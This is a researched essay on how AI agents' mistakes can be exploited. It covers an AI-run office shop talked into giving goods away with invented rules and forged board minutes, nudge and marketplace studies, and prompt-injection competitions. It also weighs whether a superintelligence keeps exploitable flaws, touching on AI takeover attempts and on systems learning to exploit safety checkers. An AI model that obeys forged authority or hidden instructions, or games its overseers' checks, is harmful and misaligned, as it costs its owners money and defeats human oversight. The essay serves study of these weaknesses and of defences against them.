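A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by sending emails or setting prices. Companies have begun to let such agents buy, sell and negotiate for people, so their mistakes can cost money. Anyone who can write a message can look for an agent's flaws, whereas a poker program's flaws can stay hidden for thousands of hands. The best-documented case of people profiting from an agent's mistakes comes from a small shop in a San Francisco office.

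### The shop that gave everybody a discount

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop for Anthropic's staff. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It could search the web, keep notes and write to wholesalers. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, posed as the wholesaler. The agent's instructions, which the software developer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

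The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others soon wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let many other people use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

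Nobody could profit from several of Claudius's mistakes. A customer offered \$100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which costs \$15 online in the US, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It missed a profit of about \$85, but nobody else gained the money. It also kept charging \$3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

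Claudius's strangest mistake was also useless to anyone trying to exploit it. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't fully understand what caused this, so a customer could hardly have planned to profit from it.

The discounts, by contrast, met all the conditions for exploiting a mistake in practice. They cost the shop money, and a 25% staff discount meant a loss on anything that had cost the shop more than three quarters of its list price. Customers could predict that Claudius would give in, and they only had to ask. The mistake also lasted. After one employee questioned the point of a staff discount when "99% of your customers" were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering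 them again within days.

Claudius refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. But Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant ordinary requests, such as those for lower prices.

### A manager and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers, and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks in which it lost money became rare.

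Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 25% discount on a \$3 drink costs the shop 75 cents, while a refund costs the full \$3, so one refund cancels the saving from avoiding four discounts. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash. Cash was a poor check on Claudius's judgement because it ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots.

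It is hard to tell how much the newer models contributed to the improvement, because the tools and instructions changed around the same time. The staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, and some had moved on to other tricks.

One engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash was ready to agree to 400 pounds at \$0.65 a pound, or \$260 in total, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price in January. If the price had risen to \$1 a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer \$140. Anyone who knew more than Cash about the onion market could have expected to profit. Then another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

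On another occasion, staff were choosing a name for the new chief executive. One of them claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which an employee called Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed this, confused the name with the job, and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. Anthropic had to step in to restore Cash as chief executive. Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price.

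### Seventy journalists and a forged board meeting

In mid-November 2025, The Wall Street Journal began a three-week trial of the machine in its newsroom. The first version again used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It followed its rules strictly while only a few people could write to it. Then the newspaper gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a giveaway that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist invented a company rule about revealing people's identities in the chat, told Claudius that it was breaking this rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

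Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than \$1,000 in the red, or about \$15 for each journalist, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new version resisted requests for lower prices at first. Then Long produced a document as supposed proof that the business existed to bring fun to the newspaper's staff, along with forged notes of a board meeting. According to the notes, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Cash discussed this with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again.

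Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long record of conversations may have overloaded the model and made it lose track of its goals. An Anthropic manager added that the model in the machine had fewer safeguards than those the company's customers use. The trial was also unusual because the journalists tricked the machine mainly for fun. Free snacks would not normally be worth hours spent forging board papers. The same effort might be worthwhile against an agent that controlled a larger budget, but its owner would presumably also take more care.

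### Accepting whatever comes first

The shop had no human manager for comparison, so we can't tell whether a person would have resisted the same pressure. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared 14 language models with people in a controlled game. A nudge, such as a pre-ticked box, influences decisions by changing how options are presented, without removing any.

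In the game, the player picks one of several baskets of prizes. A table shows how many points each kind of prize is worth but hides how many of each prize a basket contains. The player can uncover these hidden numbers one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and scores the value of the chosen basket minus the points spent uncovering numbers. Someone who picks at random earns 150 points on average, and a nearly ideal player earns about 184. The researchers ran about 300 to 340 trials for each combination of nudge, model and style of instructions. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same game.

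The table gives the figures for people and for the models that followed each nudge significantly more often than people did. The range for early suggestions comes from the preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), which covered eight of the models and reported a human figure of 37% instead of 35%.

| Nudge | People who followed it | Models that followed it more often |
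|---|---|---|
| One basket is the default | 88% | 94–100% |
| A random basket is suggested at the start | 35% | 62–99% |
| A random basket is suggested after the first choice | 25% | 42–77% |
| One row is cheaper to uncover but isn't the most valuable | 57% | 83–100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini took the default 99% of the time, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took it every time. This made them very predictable, but it didn't lower their scores. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what each prize was worth, and that basket is often a good choice. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points when there was a default, and nearly all the models reached 175 to 179. Accepting every default was a sensible policy in this game. The experiment didn't test settings where it would be a bad one, such as a shop whose owner sets the most profitable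 option as the default.

The random suggestions did more harm. In the preprint, GPT-4o and people both earned an average of 171 points without a suggestion. With a random suggestion, GPT-4o earned less than 160, even though it had an extra basket to choose from, while people still earned 171 or more. People were paid a cent for every 30 points, so at that rate GPT-4o's loss was worth about 0.4 cents a game.

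The row with the smaller penalty is harder to interpret. Uncovering a cell there took away 1 point instead of 3, so starting in that row wasn't necessarily a mistake, even when its prizes weren't the most valuable.

Strong reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better. At their standard settings, GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet followed none of these nudges significantly more often than people did. But when the researchers set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible, it accepted the default 99% of the time and the early suggestion 64% of the time. In the games with a default, a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimum, and a medium level about 100 times as much. An owner who saves money by limiting an agent's reasoning may therefore make it easier to steer.

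Cherep told the news site PsyPost that outsiders could exploit this sensitivity to influence the agents that people delegate to. He also said that nudges are harder to deal with than attacks, because a developer may be able to detect and remove an attack, while every shop has to present its goods in some order (Dolan, 2026, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*). *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) uses the term "mecha-nudge" for a change in presentation that sways AI agents but doesn't make choosing harder for people. A user who looked at a page changed in this way might not notice anything wrong.

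### Bargaining with other agents

Agents may be even easier to steer when they deal with each other. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which agents acting for 100 customers dealt with agents acting for 300 businesses. All the models tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. A business could exploit this without lying or knowing anything about the customer's agent. No real money changed hands, and no people played for comparison. People who satisfice, in Herbert Simon's sense, behave similarly, which can be sensible when searching takes a lot of time or effort.

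In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over consumer products as buyers and sellers. Some models got much better deals than others for the people they represented. Some agents went over budget or accepted unreasonable prices, and the other side could have profited from these mistakes if the sales had been real. A user who delegates haggling may therefore get a worse deal from someone with a better model, even if neither side tries to trick the other.

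### Expecting too much of people

An agent can also lose by overestimating its opponents. In one well-known game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who expects this picks 33. A player who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down to 0. Perfectly rational players who knew that everyone else was perfectly rational would all pick 0, but picking 0 usually loses against real people.

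Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, tested five models on this game: Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. They recreated 16 versions from earlier experiments with people and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports that when the target was two thirds of the average, people picked 36.73 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. When the target was half the average, people picked about 27, Claude 12.72 and Llama 2.00.

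HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that the models often play "too smart" and lose. This describes Llama fairly well. If people average 27, the target in the second game is about 13.5, and Llama missed it by more than 11. But Claude's average was less than one point away, so it judged people's reasoning almost perfectly. The models also adapted to descriptions of their opponents, picking numbers close to 0 against game theorists and higher ones against first-year students. They weren't playing for money.

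With only two players, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 never loses. For instance, if one player picks 10 and the other picks 40, the target is about 17 and the player who picked 10 wins. The models picked low numbers, but none of them explained that 0 never loses. Anyone who knows this can pick 0 and beat any model that picks a higher number.

Older models erred in the opposite direction. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player version against ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude 2. The target was two thirds of the average, and both models picked 50. Under the usual rule that the closest guess wins, any lower number would have beaten them. Someone who had learned from these models to expect high guesses would have misjudged Llama 4 badly, so knowing one model's mistakes may not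 help against later models.

### Believing the wrong message

An agent can lose money by reasoning badly or by trusting something false. Claudius made the first mistake when it sold metal cubes below cost, despite being able to look up the relevant facts, and the second when it stopped charging the journalists because of rules and board papers that somebody had made up. Better tools largely fixed the first problem, since an agent that can see what it paid for an item is less likely to sell it at a loss. They helped much less with the second, and Sonnet 4.5 with a manager still accepted a forged document.

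An ideally rational agent can fall for a lie too, but it would consider who benefits from the claim. Suppose a shopkeeper gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the board has really suspended sales, in which case minutes of the meeting would certainly turn up. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 20 chance that customers who want free snacks will forge such minutes. After seeing the minutes, the shopkeeper should put the chance that they are genuine at

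$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times0.05}\approx 2\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but Claudius had good reason to be suspicious after weeks of similar tricks, so its misplaced trust was partly an error of reasoning. It could also have asked Andon Labs whether the vote had happened.

The problem is more serious when a web page, email or document contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, models reviewed medical manuscripts that contained such instructions. Even after being warned that manuscripts might contain them, DeepSeek changed 99.4% of its 180 recommendations, Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.6%, GPT-4 83.3% and Claude 38.9%. Models sometimes followed instructions they had noticed, since DeepSeek had spotted them in 61.1% of the manuscripts and Claude in 98.8%. *Security Challenges in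 AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) reports that an attacker who could adapt and try repeatedly succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with additional safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The three sources' rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the attackers' skill differed.

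### Mistakes in unexpected places

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different Than Human Mistakes* (2025) that people's errors are fairly easy to anticipate. They tend to occur at the edge of what people know, or when people are tired or distracted, and people often realise that they are unsure. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others. A language model's mistakes are spread more evenly across easy and hard subjects, and it may be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Claudius quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk but missed that customers did not need to pay \$3 for a drink they could get free, although many new shopkeepers would find the search for suppliers harder.

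Many of the mistakes above look random only to someone who expects them to follow the human pattern. GPT-4o accepted the default every time, and Claudius reliably went back to giving discounts. Opponents couldn't predict truly random mistakes any better than the agent's owner could, but they can find habits like these by experimenting. They can then try to exploit the same habits in every other agent that runs on the same model, whereas a trick that works on one human shopkeeper may fail on the next.

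Safeguards that work for people can also fail with AI agents. Schneier and Sanders note that people have developed many systems for catching human mistakes, such as double-entry bookkeeping, and that AI may need new ones. A business often asks a second person to approve large payments, partly because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Seymour Cash was supposed to be such a check, but its mistakes were too similar to Claudius's. A person, a different model or an ordinary program that blocked any sale below cost would have been a more independent check.

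### What people have actually taken

The clearest losses in this evidence were in the two offices, where people left with real goods. Even there, the owners had invited people to test the agent and had limited how much it could lose. In the nudge study, the best estimate of the loss is a fraction of a cent per game, and in the market simulations and number games the agents lost nothing real. These studies show that opponents could influence or beat certain models, but not how much money a business would lose to customers who had to find the weakness themselves.

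Commercial agents will provide better evidence. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Their customers have less time to play pranks than Anthropic's staff, but a few may be more interested in making money from the agents' mistakes.

Many of these results may not hold for newer models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which followed every default, are old, and the reasoning models of 2025 had already reached human levels in most of the nudge tests. The numbers Llama 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked are also a poor guide to current models. The forged board papers are harder to dismiss as a problem of old models, because they fooled Sonnet 4.5, which resisted defaults and random suggestions about as well as people did. A more capable model might have been more suspicious, but it would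 still have needed a reliable way to check the papers with someone who knew the truth.

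## Do exploitable mistakes disappear as AI becomes more capable?

Some writers expect exploitable mistakes, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's trust in forged board papers, to disappear once a system is far more capable than any human. Others expect every system to keep making some exploitable mistakes, however capable it becomes.

### Errors that nobody can see coming

Yudkowsky illustrates the optimistic view of AI's competence with the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence's estimate would be wrong, but no human could tell in advance whether it would be too high or too low. Suppose someone predicts that the estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are so light that the machine will overlook some. The superintelligence could think of that reason too, and would already have corrected for it.

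He applies the same reasoning to plans. Suppose an AI cares only about making paperclips, and someone claims it will follow a plan that yields a million. If a human can think of one that yields two million, then either the AI won't follow the first plan, or the second has a flaw the human missed, or the first is better than it looks. If Anyone Builds It applies this test to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024, the site's writers asked GPT-4o whether the villain had better options, and it promptly listed several.

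One commenter condensed Yudkowsky's argument into a proof by contradiction with two premises:

1. An AI won't knowingly be biased, because it corrects any bias it knows about.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

If humans could predict one of a superintelligence's errors, the superintelligence could predict it too (the second premise) and would already have corrected it (the first). The premises therefore imply that a superintelligence has no errors humans can predict.

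The second premise has to hold for every error, which is a much stronger requirement than being better than humans overall. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 exploitable errors and finds and fixes 990 of them, while human researchers independently find 50 of the original 1,000. The system has found about twenty times as many errors as the researchers, but there is still about a 40% chance that they found at least one of the ten exploitable errors that remain.

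The first premise holds only if a system can correct whatever it notices, but the language models that reviewed medical manuscripts sometimes followed hidden instructions they had already spotted. A future system might be much better at changing its own behaviour, but that ability is separate from knowing its faults.

The argument also applies only when the gap in ability is very large, because a chess player who is moderately better than their opponent still makes some blunders that the opponent can see. So it doesn't rule out visible mistakes in a system that is slightly better than people at everything, or in one that is far better at some tasks and worse at others.

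### Better at everything or only at some things

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects that most conclusions about advanced AI don't require assuming that it is efficient relative to humans in every domain, which roughly means being smarter than them in every way. People usually discuss systems that are smarter in only some ways, and he doesn't think the danger or economic value of AI changes abruptly when the last human advantage disappears, though it does become harder at that point for humans to do anything useful. The reply to him was that people do often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would be enough, but that efficiency is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power.

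If Christiano is right, an AI could become dangerous while still making some mistakes that people can exploit. Finding such a mistake would then be poor evidence that the AI was harmless.

Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, suggests that mistakes might remain in long-term strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Lee argues that developers can train a skill only if they can evaluate the results. They can test an engineering design fairly soon, but a long-term strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement but much less reason to improve mental arithmetic, so people struggle to add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads. Lee suspects that humans may be similarly bad at engineering and not realise it because no other animal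 does it better.

Seth Herd commented on the post that people learn judgement largely from stories of other people's successes and failures. He said an AI can study those too, in some respects faster, but agreed that it might have nasty blind spots because it hasn't evolved to avoid danger. Lee answered that people tend to pass on stories that are surprising or confirm their beliefs, so readers already need some judgement to learn from them.

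Lee concludes that people would have a better chance of controlling an AI with poor strategic judgement, but he gives several reasons for caution. The AI might compensate by thinking for longer, or build a second AI that was a better strategist. If it could engineer self-replicating machines, even a chatbot's level of strategy might be enough to take over the world. In that case, its opponents might see its mistakes but be unable to exploit them.

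### A game that an intelligent agent keeps losing

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) argues that humans might be able to outsmart a superintelligence. Its "Achilles heel hypothesis" is that even a superintelligent agent can have a flaw in how it makes decisions that leads to obviously bad choices when an adversary sets up the right situation. The flaw must be one that design or training can introduce, and it must persist. It must also cause failures in unusual situations but do little or no harm in ordinary ones, so an agent with the flaw could be extremely successful for years.

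One of Casper's examples concerns causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act it expects to cause the best outcome. A predictor with access to the agent's code offers it a choice between two boxes. Before each round, the predictor works out which box the agent will choose, then puts a \$1 loss in that box and a \$3 prize in the other. The agent can decline to play.

Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the loss being in box A. By its reasoning, the boxes are worth

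$$\text{A: }-p+3(1-p)=3-4p,\qquad \text{B: }3p-(1-p)=4p-1.$$

These two values always add up to \$2, so at least one box looks worth \$1 or more. The agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so it plays, takes the box that looks better and loses a dollar. After 100 rounds it has lost \$100, although it expected a profit every time. Learning that the predictor is always right doesn't help, because the more the agent expects to choose A, the better B looks. If it thinks it is equally likely to choose either box, both look worth \$1.

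Casper thinks ordinary training could produce this kind of reasoning. An agent that compares its reward with the reward it would have received from the other choice, as the Hedge algorithm does, will tend to learn causal decision theory. An agent that learns only from the rewards it actually receives would find that it loses a dollar when it plays and nothing when it declines.

Casper notes that in a related game, an agent that follows causal decision theory would want to rewrite its own code beforehand, but would still make the losing choice if it had to play without rewriting itself. This challenges the premise that an AI corrects every bias it knows about. But an agent that can rewrite itself can avoid that choice, and Casper concedes that most of these flaws probably wouldn't survive if an agent built a successor. He adds that knowing about a flaw may be enough to fix it, and that an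 AI could learn about its flaws by reading his paper.

The game also needs a very capable predictor. If the agent could toss a coin in private, the predictor couldn't foresee its choice, and the agent would gain an average of \$1 a round. A powerful enough agent might also ignore the rules and take the prize. Casper notes that offering an AI a real reward might be a simpler way to control it.

Commenters on his forum post, *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, discussed using paradoxes as a last line of defence against a hostile AI. One suggested keeping the best paradoxes secret, but gave them only about a 0.1% chance of working. Another expected that any AI these puzzles could stop would get stuck on them on its own, and worried more about an AI that they wouldn't slow down much.

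### Exploitable by default

Casper's examples are mostly thought experiments, whereas FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues from attacks that worked. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says that FAR.AI's researchers know of no machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial problem and has withstood a well-resourced attack. Even programs that play the board game Go far better than any human lost to such attacks.

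Image recognition shows how slowly defences have improved. In 2013, researchers described how tiny changes to an image could make a program misidentify it. Almost a decade later, one of the best defences could guarantee the right answer for only 54.6% of images in a standard test, even when the attacker was limited to changes too small for people to see. Without tampering, a program from 2012 had identified 62% of the images correctly, and the best programs had reached 91% by the time the defence was reported.

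Protecting image-recognition programs against attacks also tends to make them less accurate on ordinary images. If the same is true of other kinds of AI, a developer competing to release the most capable system has a reason to leave some weaknesses in place.

FAR.AI's researchers also give reasons for hope. Greater capability often makes systems harder to attack, and some weaknesses may simply be a sign that current systems are less intelligent than they appear. Defenders can also win eventually. An encryption standard introduced in 1975 was broken by 1999, but there is no known practical attack on the one adopted in 2001.

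In March 2023, the researchers gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that this problem would be solved before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. They count the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The 65% total chance of a solution could therefore include cases where anyone can permanently trick an AI into handing over 10% more in a trade.

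### Do bigger models resist attack better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested how a model's size affects its resistance to attack. They trained models on simple tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam, and then added a short string of text to the input, meant to make the model change a correct answer. In one family of models, Pythia, the largest was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest.

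Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against one model than against another about a fiftieth of its size. When the task was to judge which of two words was longer, size made no apparent difference.

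Training against attacks worked much better. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked a model, added the altered texts to its training data and trained it again. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to less than 20%. But in training, the attack strings came at the end of the text. Larger models also learned to resist strings placed nine-tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Fixing one weakness may therefore leave a closely related one open.

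Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power that attackers and defenders needed. For any given model size, the attack succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computing power. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. The largest model they tested had about 14 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the trend holds for much larger systems.

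*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a competition in which more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall, but with many exceptions. For instance, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to manipulate.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by hiding instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. To succeed, an attack usually had to leave no trace in the model's final answer. Every model was vulnerable, and success rates were only weakly related to capability. They ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are capable models, so the 17-fold difference suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal.

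The participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause, whereas real attackers often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

A newer test, *INFUSE* (2026), evaluated 19 models, including GPT-5.4. Attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, or 15.4% according to a simpler automatic rule. Models released well after those in the early studies were therefore still vulnerable, though the tests are too different to show that models have become easier to attack since the competition.

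Longer reasoning may make models harder to exploit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that one open model, QwQ-32B, resisted about 35% of hidden instructions when limited to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, and about 75% when allowed 16,000. In the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, however, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

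### Random errors and systematic ones

In Yudkowsky's argument, a superintelligence can make errors as long as nobody can predict them. More capable models might therefore become hard to exploit because their errors become more random, even if they still make many.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that answers B every time has a systematic error, or bias. If it answers A on one run, C on the next and D on another, much of its error is variance, meaning that it comes from inconsistency between runs. The two add up in the formula

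$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science, programming and safety questions, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

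In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on those was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

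Random errors are harder to exploit than systematic ones, unless the opponent can try many times and keep the best result. Suppose an agent sells items worth \$100 each. If it always asks for \$90, any buyer gains \$10 on the first purchase and can tell others to do the same. Now suppose each price is instead drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$10. A buyer who must take the first price gains nothing on average. But a buyer who can ask 20 times and take the lowest price gains about \$19 on average, nearly twice as much as from the systematic error.

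The seller could defend itself simply by refusing to change its first price, or by calculating the price 25 times and quoting the average. Averaging would cut the standard deviation to \$2 and the patient buyer's gain to less than \$4, but it wouldn't correct a price that was always \$10 too low. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern with o4-mini on science questions, where combining several answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. They point out that an agent often can't average its actions in the real world, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next.

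Another reason not to rely on randomness is that Hägele and colleagues measured errors on questions that nobody had designed to exploit a particular model. An attacker looks for unusual inputs on which the model fails reliably, and such inputs could exist even if the model's ordinary errors are almost entirely random.

### Reliability and the length of a task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months. Its measures included whether agents got the same result on repeated runs, coped with faulty tools and recognised when they were likely to fail. Reliability improved much less than accuracy. The tests covered natural variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

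One of the measures Rabanser and colleagues use gives an agent a consistency score of $(2p-1)^2$ on a task, where $p$ is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They prefer a system with predictable failures to one with fewer but unpredictable failures. This makes sense for an owner, who can avoid the tasks on which the agent fails, but an opponent would also prefer the predictable agent because it is easier to lead into those tasks.

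METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, separates what a model can do from what it does dependably. It estimates the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that a model completes 50% of the time, and the shorter length that it completes 80% of the time. A large gap between them doesn't have to mean that the model has a particular weakness. Suppose failures strike at random, at a constant rate throughout a task. If $h$ is the length of task that the model completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

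$$P(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

A model that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would then complete 80% of 3.2-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes or less. An opponent who knew these rates still wouldn't know when the model would next fail.

A model that fails often can still be formidable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that in April 2026 a model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and had to succeed in turn, its success rate would be about 96% per step. Ten attempts are too few to measure the overall success rate precisely, but an attacker with an independent 30% chance on each attempt would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

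The network's defenders can lower that figure without making any single attempt less likely to succeed. If they detect half of the failed attempts and permanently lock the model out the first time they detect one, its overall chance of success falls to about 46%, no matter how many attempts it would otherwise have made. The model's failures help the defenders only if the defenders notice them and respond.

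### Who gets to try again?

A customer who fails to trick a shop's agent can usually try again, and so can thousands of other customers. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. But 95 attacks that succeeded against a Qwen model failed against every closed model in the competition.

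People facing a hostile superintelligence could try thousands of tricks on a copy of it if they could reset the copy after every test, because it would not remember earlier attempts. Without a copy, they would have to try each trick on the real system, and a failed attempt might warn it or leave them unable to try again.

When developers use one AI system to check whether another is safe, the system being checked may also get repeated tries. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive system because it fails a single check. The company would probably adjust the training and run the check again, giving the system several chances to exploit the checker's weaknesses. The danger is greatest if training directly rewards the system for satisfying the checker, because the system can then learn to exploit the checker's mistakes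 without anyone intending it to.

A weakness may not last after someone first exploits it. Libratus repaired some of its weaknesses overnight, and Timber Hill eventually changed the rule that the Norwegian traders had exploited. A language model whose weights stay fixed can keep a weakness until its developer retrains it, and Howe and colleagues' results suggest that the new version may still fail against a slightly different attack. A system that could study its own failures and redesign itself might fix a weakness after a single loss.

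People can learn from an AI's mistakes too. Herd raised the possibility that an early AI would bungle an attempt to take over the world and alert people enough to prevent a second attempt. He thought this much luck was "moderately unlikely".
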